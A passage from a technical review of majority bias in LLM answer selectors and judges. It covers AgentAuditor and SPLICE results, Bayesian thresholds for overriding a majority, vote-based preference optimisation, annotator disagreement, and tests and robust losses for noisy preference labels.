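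The description of AgentAuditor's training data changed between the two versions of the paper, but oddly its scores did not. Both main tables include AgentAuditor scores for the same four groups of agents on the same four benchmarks, and all sixteen are identical to two decimal places. The original experiments may already have used mixed data, or the revision may have kept the old results, so we can't tell from the scores which training data produced them.

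### How often it corrects the majority

Replacing the vote with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by 1.0 to 5.7 points in those sixteen comparisons, averaging about 3.2. The agents and auditors were small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored over 92% with the vote.

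Yang and colleagues also report results separately for questions where the majority was right and where it was wrong. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor kept 97.3% of the right majority answers and corrected 65.4% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would beat the majority vote whenever the majority was wrong on more than about 4% of the questions, the point at which its corrections (0.654 × 4%) roughly equal its losses (0.027 × 96%). A high score on majority-wrong questions alone would mean little, because the vote always scores zero on them and any selector that sometimes overrides it will do better.

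On AMC, it kept 91.7% of the correct majority answers and corrected 81.8% of the wrong ones. These figures probably come from very few questions, since they match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11. An ordinary judge corrected 72.7%, which matches 8 out of 11, so the nine-point difference may come from a single question.

The larger tests use MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Three agents answered each question, and every selector chose from the same three solutions.

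| Accuracy, % | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary judge | 30.5 | 58.5 |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2 | 63.4 |

Training added 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 2.4 on TriviaQA. For most of the vote's errors, no selector could have chosen the right answer, because none of the three agents had found it. This was true of 83% of the errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

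The published percentages let us calculate how many wrong majority answers each selector corrected and how many correct ones it replaced with wrong answers. By coincidence, the majority was wrong on 287 questions in each of MuSiQue and TriviaQA. Among the questions on which the agents disagreed, the majority was right on 356 in MuSiQue and 687 in TriviaQA.

| Selector | MuSiQue: wrong majorities corrected | MuSiQue: right majorities lost | TriviaQA: wrong majorities corrected | TriviaQA: right majorities lost |
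|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 147 | 131 | 152 | 192 |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 124 | 63 | 105 | 73 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 186 | 80 | 137 | 32 |

On TriviaQA, the ordinary judge corrected more wrong majorities than any other method, but it still did worse than the vote because it overturned even more right ones. Training AgentAuditor led it to correct more wrong majorities and overturn fewer right ones. On MuSiQue, training led it to correct 62 more wrong majorities but also to overturn 17 more right ones. With only three agents, a "majority" is at most two answers against one, and where all three disagree it is the answer that the tie-breaking rule picked. We can therefore infer little from these results about how the auditor would treat a majority of 50 to 10.

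### Choosing the minority by habit

A developer who wants a selector to resist the majority might train it only on questions the majority gets wrong. Every label then favours the less popular answer, so a selector could score 100% in training by comparing support counts and picking the answer with the lower one. On disputed questions where the majority is right 75% of the time, that selector would score 25%.

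*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses the term "snob effect" for a preference for the less popular option. Its test presents two opinions and attributes one to the majority, then swaps the opinions' labels. A model that judges by content changes the label it picks. A model that sticks with the majority's label shows the bandwagon effect, and one that sticks with the other label shows the snob effect. A selector trained only on questions where the majority is wrong could show the snob effect and still pass a test that measured only conformity.

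Such training does not always have this result, if the first version of the AgentAuditor paper described its data correctly. Its auditor still chose the majority answer in 97.3% of the GSM8K cases where that answer was right. A short training run that changes few of a model's weights may leave most of its earlier behaviour in place. The risk is lower with a less strict filter, like that of the NVIDIA selection study, which used only lists in which at most half of the solutions were correct.

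### When the minority needs three-to-one evidence

Hiding the support counts avoids both habits. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) recommends leaving majority opinion out of the judge's prompt, so that the verdict depends only on the quality of the answers. This makes sense when the stated majority is arbitrary, but a count taken from real candidates is evidence, and a selector that ignores it loses some accuracy.

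Bayes' rule determines how much weight a selector should give the majority. If the majority is right on 75% of disputed questions, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1 before the selector reads the answers. If the evidence from reading them favours the minority by 2 to 1, the odds are still 3 to 2 for the majority, and choosing the minority answer would be wrong 60% of the time. If that evidence favours the minority by 4 to 1, the odds become 4 to 3 for the minority, which would be right 57% of the time. The selector should therefore choose the minority answer only when the evidence favours it by more than 3 to 1.

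An example with invented figures shows what a selector gains by combining the two. Suppose that reading the answers gives strong evidence on half of the questions, pointing to the right answer 90% of the time, and weak evidence on the other half, pointing to the right answer 60% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 for strong evidence and 1.5 to 1 for weak evidence, so only the strong evidence exceeds the threshold.

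| Selector | Right majorities kept | Wrong majorities corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the count | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Reads the answers and ignores the count | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reads the answers and requires 3-to-1 evidence | 95% | 45% | 82.5% |
| Always picks the minority | 0% | 100% | 25% |

The best selector in the table corrects fewer wrong majorities than the one that ignores how many candidates gave each answer. The calculation assumes that reading the candidates is equally reliable whether the majority is right or wrong. If many candidates share a mistake because it is easy to make, the selector may make it too, and would then correct fewer wrong majorities than calculated.

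How strong the evidence must be to justify overriding the majority depends on the questions. On TriviaQA, the majority was right on 687 of the 974 disputed questions that had at least one right answer among the candidates, so the evidence against it would need to exceed 2.4 to 1. On MuSiQue, the majority was right on 356 of 643 such questions, so odds of just over 1.2 to 1 would be enough. The trained auditor did override the majority more often on MuSiQue, on 50% of the disputed questions compared with 26% on TriviaQA.

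The size of the majority also matters, but less when candidates share errors. In the earlier example, where the model has a misconception on 20% of the questions, a 5–2 split favours the majority by only 3.1 to 1, compared with almost 13 to 1 if those questions were excluded. A 4–3 split gives odds of 1.6 to 1, and even a unanimous vote among a very large number of candidates can't raise the odds above 4 to 1.

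Balanced pairs can still be useful for training because they teach the selector to judge the content, and the developer can add the evidence from the count afterwards. If the majority is right 75% of the time, the developer adds ln 3 to the majority answer's score. This is straightforward with a reward model. With a DPO-trained judge, the developer has to add it to the implicit reward, because β inflates the judge's own log-odds. By the one-token formula, with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, if the judge gives the minority answer a probability of 99.9%, that probability corresponds to evidence of only about 2 to 1. This is too weak to override the majority, which takes evidence stronger than 3 to 1, or a probability above about 99.998%.

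### A selector that can keep the original answer

The same trade-off arises when the default is an existing answer instead of the majority's. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, study workflows in which each agent can read the work of only certain others. In their example, one agent plans a flight with a stop in a third country, but the agent that checks visa rules never learns of the stop, so the itinerary omits a transit visa. Their system, SPLICE, adds a link between two agents, passes on the missing facts and reruns the affected agents to produce a second answer. A selector then decides whether to adopt the second answer or keep the original.

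Gong and colleagues train the selector on correct labels, which they produce by scoring both answers against a reference and marking each change as beneficial, neutral or harmful. They first fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict these labels, then apply DPO with the right label as the preferred text and a wrong one as the rejected text. The selector receives both answers, an estimate of the original answer's score, and measurements from inside the workflow, including how much the receiving agent rewrote, whether the new content came from the message, and whether that content reached the final answer.

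A selector trained on correct labels could learn a shortcut here too. In the 535 training requests for tool use, the added link changed the answer on 115, improving 70 and making 45 worse. A selector that always chose the changed answer would therefore be right on 61% of those 115 without reading anything.

SPLICE guards against harmful changes with a weighted rule. It adopts the new answer only if

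P(benefit) × (1 − s) > P(harm) × s,

where s is the predicted score of the original answer, between 0 and 1. At s = 0.75, benefit has to be more than three times as likely as harm. The threshold matches the one for overriding a 75% majority, but the reason is different. The weights represent what is at stake, because an answer that already scores 0.75 can gain at most 0.25 and lose up to 0.75. If answers were always entirely right or entirely wrong, and the selector's probabilities were accurate, it would be enough for benefit to be more likely than harm.

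In one test case, a user wanted short web links for social media posts. The original answer explained that the request had failed because an access token was missing. The new answer was a smooth tutorial that left out the failure, and 76% of its added content came from neither the message nor the agent's earlier material. The selector put the chance of benefit at 0.37 and the chance of harm at 0.06, a ratio of about 6 to 1. But the original answer's predicted score of 0.94 raised the ratio needed to switch to almost 16 to 1, so SPLICE kept the original. Switching would have lost the full point.

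Gong and colleagues tested variants of the selector on 230 held-out tool-use requests, running SPLICE on half of them:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original answers only | 0.635 |
| Every new answer adopted | 0.673 |
| Selector without the workflow measurements | 0.671 |
| Selector without the weights s and 1 − s | 0.674 |
| Selector with fine-tuning but no DPO | 0.682 |
| Full selector | 0.686 |

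The workflow measurements and the weights made a clear difference, but DPO added only 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The experiment therefore supports training a selector to weigh benefit against harm, but does not show that this requires DPO.

DPO may even work against the weighted rule, which depends on the sizes of the two probabilities and not only on which is larger. Gong and colleagues used β = 0.1. If fine-tuning had already trained the selector to treat benefit as 1.2 times as likely as harm, DPO's theoretical optimum would raise this ratio to more than 7 to 1, enough to exceed the threshold for an original answer with a score of 0.75. The moderate probabilities in the example suggest that training stopped well short of this optimum.

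## What is lost when human votes become one majority label?

When there is no answer key, developers often ask several people to compare two answers and keep only the majority's choice. The people in the minority may have made a mistake or may want something different. The label doesn't show how many people disagreed or why.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Suppose five annotators compare two answers to the seating question, and three prefer 120 to the correct 24. They disagree about a fact, and a careful explanation should convince all five that 24 is right. Now suppose five people compare two answers to a request for a quick dinner. Three prefer a chicken curry and two, who are vegetarians, prefer a mushroom curry. No explanation would settle this disagreement. Both 3–2 votes produce the same training label as a 5–0 vote would.

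Disagreements between annotators often seem to reflect real differences in perception. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues this, citing research on politeness ratings in which annotators' demographics influenced their labels.

Users of a published preference dataset usually can't recover the individual votes. In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* noted that the vast majority of datasets either used one rater per pair or released only the aggregated preference. The paper also warns against treating one rater's choice as unanimous, because a single vote is weak evidence of what everyone prefers.

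### Vote-based preference optimisation

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the majority label with an estimate of how likely people are to prefer each answer. Their method, vote-based preference optimisation, starts from a Beta(c, c) prior, a distribution over that probability which is symmetric around 0.5. After v₁ votes for the first answer and v₂ for the second, Bayes' rule turns the prior into Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c), which has the mean

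p̂ = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

This amounts to adding c imaginary votes to each side. With c = 1, which corresponds to a uniform prior, a single vote gives 2/3 (0.67), a 3–2 vote gives 4/7 (0.57), and a 5–0 vote gives 6/7 (0.86). A larger c pulls every estimate closer to 0.5, so c = 10 gives 0.52 for the 3–2 vote and 0.60 for the 5–0 vote. The formula treats votes as independent, so it overstates the evidence when annotators share a misconception.

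The estimate then serves as a soft target, meaning a target probability between 0 and 1. If Δ is the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second, the DPO version of the loss is

L = −p̂ ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p̂) ln σ(−Δ).

The loss is lowest at Δ = logit(p̂), which is 0.29 for the 3–2 vote and 1.79 for the 5–0 vote. Beyond that point, the gradient reduces the gap between the two scores, which never happens under ScPO's weighting. A reward model can use the same loss with its own scores. In IPO, the target shift of 1/(2τ) becomes (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ).

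For a judge with a one-token verdict and a neutral reference model, the earlier formulas give these probabilities for the majority's choice:

| Training target | Reward model | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 vote, p̂ = 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 5–0 vote, p̂ = 0.86 | 0.86 | above 0.9999999 | 0.97 |
| Majority label | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | 0.993 |

Soft targets give DPO a finite optimum, but dividing by β still makes the judge far more confident than the voters were.

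### How much the vote counts helped

Cho and colleagues trained models to write answers rather than judge them. Their main dataset pairs Reddit comments and uses each comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) as its vote count. In one discussion of sugar in recipes, four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary DPO treats 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9, while the soft targets for these pairs are 0.52 and 0.91 respectively.

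GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. These are the win rates on prompts from outside the Reddit data, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points:

| Win rate, % | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9 | 32.7 |
| DPO with a target of 0.7 for every pair | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| DPO with vote-based targets | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| IPO | 56.4 | 51.9 |
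| IPO with vote-based targets | 56.5 | 51.7 |

The largest gain is on LLaMA, where ordinary DPO made the model worse. A fixed target of 0.7 recovered 19 of the 23 points, so most of that gain doesn't need vote counts. On Pythia, the fixed target made results worse, while the vote-based target improved them by less than one standard deviation. IPO, which already limits the margin, hardly improved when vote counts were used on these prompts.

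The result on Pythia also depends on c. Cho and colleagues tried five values between 0.3 and 100 on the same test prompts, and only c = 1, the value in the main results, beat ordinary DPO. The other four scored between 48.3% and 53.1%.

The "votes" in these experiments are also an imperfect stand-in for a panel of annotators. Reddit users vote on comments one at a time and may not have read both of the comments being compared. In a second dataset, the counts came from GPT-4's marks out of ten rather than from people. A mark of s counted as 2ˢ votes, so marks of 8 and 7 became 256 votes against 128, giving a target of 0.67. Vote-based DPO raised the win rate on that dataset's prompts from 50.1% to 57.4%, which supports using graded targets but is not evidence about human disagreement.

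### Accuracy and confidence when annotators share a standard

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, show that a majority label is often no better as training data than the raw votes, even when annotators disagree only because they make mistakes. In their model, m annotators label each of n examples. All apply the same linear rule but make independent random errors, which are more frequent near the boundary between the two classes. Cheng and colleagues compare logistic regression on all nm labels with logistic regression on the n majority labels.

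When the features are normally distributed and n is large, the variance of the estimated rule falls in proportion to 1/m if the regression uses every label, but only to 1/√m if it uses majority labels. Apart from constant factors, 25 annotators therefore reduce the variance 25-fold with every label and fivefold with majority labels. A label carries information about the rule only where its outcome is uncertain. The majority vote of 25 annotators is uncertain only on examples where individual annotators are close to evenly split, and the share of such examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

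Majority labels also inflate a model's confidence. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing answer A, a majority of 25 chooses A 98% of the time, so a model fitted to majority labels learns 98% instead of 70%. The log-odds rise almost fivefold, from 0.85 to 4.0. Cheng and colleagues prove that this inflation grows in proportion to the square root of the number of annotators.

The advantage of using every label depends on modelling annotators' errors correctly. If some annotators are much more careful than others and the regression ignores this, extra labels eventually stop improving the estimated rule, while the majority-label estimate keeps improving at its slower rate. Estimating each annotator's reliability restores the faster rate, but requires a record of who cast each vote.

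On 108 photographs of two similar bird species, each with 39 labels, using all the labels gave better accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities than using the majority label. On 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the two methods hardly differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of them. A gap appeared on 441 images where at most 90% of the annotators agreed. Keeping all the votes will therefore probably bring little benefit if most pairs of answers are easy to judge.

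The theory applies most directly to a reward model with fixed internal representations, because fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression on the difference between two answers' representations. But the theory assumes that everyone uses the same rule, which isn't true of the vegetarians.

### A minority that leaves no trace

Suppose the request for a quick dinner has three candidate answers, and many annotators compare each pair. Sixty per cent of them rank chicken curry first, mushroom curry second and plain lentils last. The other 40% are vegetarians, who rank mushroom first, lentils second and chicken last.

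| Comparison | Individual votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken or mushroom | 60% to 40% | Chicken |
| Chicken or lentils | 60% to 40% | Chicken |
| Mushroom or lentils | 100% to 0% | Mushroom |

The last column would be the same if there were no vegetarians. Any method trained on that column alone, whether a reward model or DPO, learns to rank chicken first, because the column contains no evidence that 40% of people would like it least.

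Individual votes can lead to a different winner. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything, such as an annotator's diet, that affects the annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model fitted to individual votes ranks answers by Borda count if all pairs are compared equally often. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Mushroom curry averages 70%, chicken 60% and lentils 20% if we leave out each answer's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

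The reward model therefore chooses the mushroom curry, which is nobody's last choice. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations for this example puts mushroom 0.31 above chicken, and chicken 1.24 above lentils. With only one score per answer, the model can't reproduce all three vote shares, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer mushroom to chicken, when only 40% do.

Like a reward model, DPO on candidate answers gives each answer one score, so at its optimum it ranks them the same way. A judge that compares pairs doesn't have to give each answer a single score. By the one-token formula, a neutral judge trained on individual votes picks the majority's choice in each comparison, so it picks chicken over both alternatives. Keeping every vote can therefore change a reward model's choice without changing a pairwise judge's.

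Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences in a Borda count. If the meat eaters claimed to like mushroom curry least, its average would fall to 40% and chicken would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

Even complete votes don't show how much each person cares. In another of their examples, an assistant advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to those who need it. With invented numbers, if 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% each gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units, yet users vote 80% to 20% against including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average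 benefit from comparisons alone.

### A spread of scores

A reward model can represent disagreement if it outputs a distribution over scores. In one version of distributional preference learning, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The loss for a pair in which annotators prefer A to B is

−ln Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The standard deviation represents variation in people's judgments, and doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

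A selector can then avoid divisive answers by ranking on a low percentile. Suppose chicken has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and mushroom has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by the mean selects chicken, but ranking by the first percentile selects mushroom, which scores 0.13 there compared with −2.5 for chicken.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without indicating which criterion applied. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A version that learned a probability for each of several score levels did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their mean score, but 13.4% when it ranked them by the first percentile. Its accuracy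 on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, two points below the ordinary model's.

HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, but a model can still learn about disagreement from conflicting labels on different pairs. Majority labels would remove many of those conflicts. Ranking answers by a low percentile of their scores is also a poor rule for factual questions. If annotators disagreed on the seating problem because some forgot about rotations, the correct answer would also have a wide spread of scores, and the selector would penalise it for their mistake.

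### Asking a judge how people would vote

A judge trained on individual votes can express disagreement as a probability, once the developer has undone DPO's sharpening of the probabilities. This doesn't work with majority labels, because they don't record the vote share. The developer can also prompt the judge to write how many people out of five would prefer each answer.

Recent results from other labelling tasks give reason to doubt such written estimates. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested language models on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models asked for a vote count, or for the judgments of individual annotators, did not consistently match the annotators better than models asked for one label. Smaller Arabic models had more difficulty producing a vote count than a yes or no. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a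 comparison on emotion labels in which language models reliably identified the most common human label but not the spread of labels around it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) says similar research found partial agreement that varied from model to model.

### Training on individual labels

Training on the votes also gave mixed results in the sexism study. Classifiers trained on vote shares or on individual annotators' labels agreed with the annotators on different comments than classifiers trained on majority labels did, but not much more often overall. Those trained on vote shares gave contested comments slightly higher disagreement scores than unanimous ones. Their advantage over a simple word-frequency model was only 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These models classified single comments, so the results apply only by analogy to judges that compare answers.

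Vote shares record how many people disagreed but not who they were. A 3–2 vote gives a target of 0.57 whether the two dissenters were vegetarians or careless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a model for hate-speech labels that keeps this information. It has one shared network and a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. A selector built this way could learn that the same people reject every meat dish. It would still need a rule for whose preferences to follow, such as those of the person asking.

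Tests can also hide the minority's votes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists accuracy against the majority vote among the traditional measures of how well language models agree with people. On that measure, a judge is counted as wrong if it agrees with two of five annotators against the other three. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, also scores classifiers against the vote-based estimate with c = 1. In a 3–2 vote, a classifier then gets 0.57 of a point if it matches the majority and 0.43 if it matches the minority.

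## How can majority bias be detected and reduced?

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a selector judges answers by their content or copies the majority. To find out, a developer needs to test the selector on questions with known answers and score it separately on those the majority gets right and those it gets wrong.

### Counting rescues and regressions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 such questions. The majority answer is right on 700 and wrong on the other 300. At least one candidate is right on 100 of those 300, and no candidate is right on the remaining 200. Majority voting therefore scores 70%, and no selector can score above 80%.

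Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call an override a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and a regression if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Four selectors could give these results:

| Right majorities kept | Majority-wrong questions recovered | Rescues | Regressions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
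| 97% | 65% | 65 | 21 | 74.4% |
| 90% | 65% | 65 | 70 | 69.5% |
| 95% | 35% | 35 | 35 | 70.0% |

A selector that keeps 97% of the right majorities and recovers 65% of the majority-wrong questions gets 44 more answers right than the majority vote. A selector with the same recovery rate that keeps only 90% of the right majorities gets 5 fewer right. Right majorities are seven times as common as majority-wrong questions here, so losing one percentage point of them cancels seven points of recovery. The selectors in the first and last rows have the same overall accuracy, although one never overrides the vote and the other makes 35 rescues and 35 regressions.

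Some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. With R rescues and D regressions among O overrides on N questions, accuracy changes by

(R − D)/N = (O/N) × (R/O − D/O).

Suppose the selector that gained 44 answers also replaced one wrong answer with another 60 times. It would then have overridden the vote on 14.6% of questions. Of those overrides, 45% would have corrected a wrong answer and 14% would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

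The developer should also report how many errors no selector could fix because every candidate answer was wrong. Here, that was true of 200 of the vote's 300 errors, so better candidates could help more than a better selector.

### How often overrides help

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three language models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose an answer, it correctly overrode the majority 70 times but wrongly overrode it 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with majority voting. The study also tested a small classifier that used 22 features of each debate, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. It correctly overrode the majority only 39 times but wrongly overrode it just 9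 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose its threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. The best single threshold for all six datasets gave a gain of 1.1 points. They also counted the majority as right on all 511 other splits. If both answers were wrong on some of those, the figure of 94 wrong overrides overstates the harm the judge did.

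Ma and Zhang studied overrides that can introduce new answers. They tested three open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, on 150 competition mathematics questions, starting from a majority vote over 16 responses. They then collected eight more answers and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. The eight answers came from the same model reasoning again, from Python programs it wrote, or from a second model acting as a helper. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

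| Source of the eight answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. In 31% of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the mistake. Programs did better, and raising k from 5 to 6 cut their regressions from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero while reducing rescues only from 2.81 to 2.59. But at k = 8, the programs changed the answer on only eight distinct questions, too few to show how reliable such overrides are.

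No combination of two models clearly beat the stronger model alone, so the large gains from a more accurate helper are less useful than they look. With Qwen3-30B as the helper, R1-8B's accuracy rose by 14 points at k = 5, but a simple vote over Qwen3-30B's eight answers was at least as accurate and did not need R1-8B's 16 responses.

When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was among the original 16 responses only 43% of the time, so choosing among those responses could not have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes. In a separate experiment, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among R1-8B's five most frequent answers. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions.

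A verifier's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it does on close votes. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) replaced one of seven votes on whether a response was correct with a verifier's verdict, which can change the result only when a single vote decides it. On those questions, one verifier raised accuracy by 24.2 points, but when the verifier and the voting model swapped roles, accuracy fell by 11.2 points. When the panel voted on final answers in the usual way, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant.

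### Why agreement and confidence are poor warning signs

A developer cannot count rescues on new questions because the correct answers are unknown, so an easily computed signal that the vote is likely to be wrong would be useful. Bahuguna looked for one in his August 2026 study of graduate-level science questions, in which voting lowered accuracy on most individual questions.

Bahuguna first tried a rule based on agreement among answers. It drew eight answers, accepted the most frequent one if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. The rule scored 36.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 31.2% with Llama-3-8B, almost the same as always voting over 64 (36.9% and 31.3%). None of the 22 settings he tried did meaningfully better. The rule used about a third fewer samples, but it did not identify the questions on which voting hurt, and Bahuguna could not explain why.

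He then tried token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. A rule based on average entropy also failed to improve on voting, but this time he found a reason. Only one of the roughly 602 tokens in a response was the answer, so including it barely changed the average, from 0.2237 to 0.2232. The average therefore measured almost nothing but the fluency of the surrounding text.

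Measuring confidence at the answer token did not solve the problem. When a Qwen response disagreed with the most frequent answer, the model typically still gave its own answer odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. Across all questions, 82% of right responses and 76% of wrong ones passed a high confidence threshold. But a selector has to choose among responses to the same question, and there confidence was no higher for right responses than for wrong ones. Bahuguna could test this signal on only one model.

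### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can test more directly whether a selector follows popularity by changing its input and checking whether the verdict changes. Reordering the input is a common test, and the other tests below are original suggestions. A judge that samples its text can change its verdict by chance, so the developer should first run each unchanged prompt several times and measure how often the verdict changes, as a baseline.

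| Change to the input | Result if the selector judges content | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the stated support counts | The verdict changes only when the answers are hard to tell apart | It relies too heavily on the counts |
| Hide the counts | Accuracy is similar on right and wrong majorities | If it recovers more wrong majorities and loses more right ones, it was using the counts |
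| Reorder the candidates | The verdict stays the same | It favours certain positions |
| Add copies of a wrong answer | The verdict stays the same | It treats repetition as evidence |

Swapping the counts should change some verdicts, because a real count is evidence. Suppose the majority is right on 75% of disputed questions. Swapping the counts then changes the odds from 3 to 1 for an answer to 3 to 1 against it. A selector that weighs the evidence correctly would change its verdict if the content of the answers favoured either one by less than 3 to 1. A selector that also switches when the answers are easy to check gives the counts too much weight. One that switches towards the answer with the lower count has learned to favour minority answers.

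To hide the counts from a selector that sees all the candidates, the developer should show only one solution for each distinct answer. Otherwise, the selector can count the solutions itself. Even if hiding the counts doesn't change the selector's choices, it may still have learned what popular answers tend to look like. A preference for the first position also looks like majority bias if the prompt always lists the most popular answer first.

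The duplication test is the easiest to interpret, because an exact copy adds no evidence. It also works for selection rules that are not language models. In the earlier seating example with invented scores, the correct answer, 24, won the weighted vote by 1.80 to 1.50. Adding two copies of a typical solution ending in 120, each scoring 0.30, would raise 120's total to 2.10 and make it the winner. Pessimistic verification would still choose 24, by 0.52 to 0.16. Paraphrased copies make the test harder and resemble cases where agents repeat each other's reasoning.

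### Correcting the labels

The most direct remedy is to replace vote labels with labels from answer keys or unit tests. Developers have successfully trained in this way several selectors, including the NVIDIA model that chooses from a list of solutions. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found 20% to 40% of preference data, from both human and machine annotators, to be incorrect or ambiguous.

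Where there is no answer key, experts can check a small sample of questions. A random sample is inefficient for measuring recovery. In a random sample of 200 from the 1,000 questions in the example above, the majority would be wrong on only about 20, so an estimated recovery rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. If the experts instead checked 200 questions on which the candidates disagreed, and the majority was wrong on a quarter of them, the margin would be about 13 points. They should also check some unanimous answers, since the candidates may all share a misconception.

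A small checked set can also train a simple selector. He and colleagues trained and tested their 22-feature classifier on 686 labelled splits. That was enough for the classifier, though it would be a small set for training a language model.

### Choosing the pairs

A developer who has correct labels can balance the pairs so that the right answer has more support in half of them and less in the other half. Right and wrong majorities should also have leads of similar size. If right majorities usually win by 7 to 1 and wrong ones by 5 to 3, a selector could learn to favour answers with large leads regardless of their content. Balancing is harder when wrong majorities are rare. With 400 pairs where the majority is right and 100 where it is wrong, the developer has to either discard 300 of the 400 or give the 100 four times the weight, and the extra weight makes the selector more likely to memorise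 them. AgentAuditor trained on balanced pairs, but its results don't isolate the benefit of balancing.

Balancing is impossible with vote labels, because the preferred answer always has more support. Developers can instead drop pairs with a small vote margin. ScPO tested this filter, but only on models that write answers. In the earlier example with misconceptions on 20% of questions, keeping only pairs where at least four of five votes agree discards 44% of the pairs and raises the share of correct labels from 70% to 77%. But on the questions with a misconception, the share of wrong labels rises from 84% to 94%, because the filter removes many of the close votes that the correct answer happened to win.

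### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach is to keep the labels but change the loss. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, L_rev the loss with its label reversed, and ε the share of labels that are wrong. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO, from 2023, uses

L_conservative = (1 − ε) L + ε L_rev.

Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft target, 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training stops widening the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards at 1.39, where the model gives the labelled preference a probability of 80%.

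Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

L_robust = ( (1 − ε) L − ε L_rev ) / (1 − 2ε).

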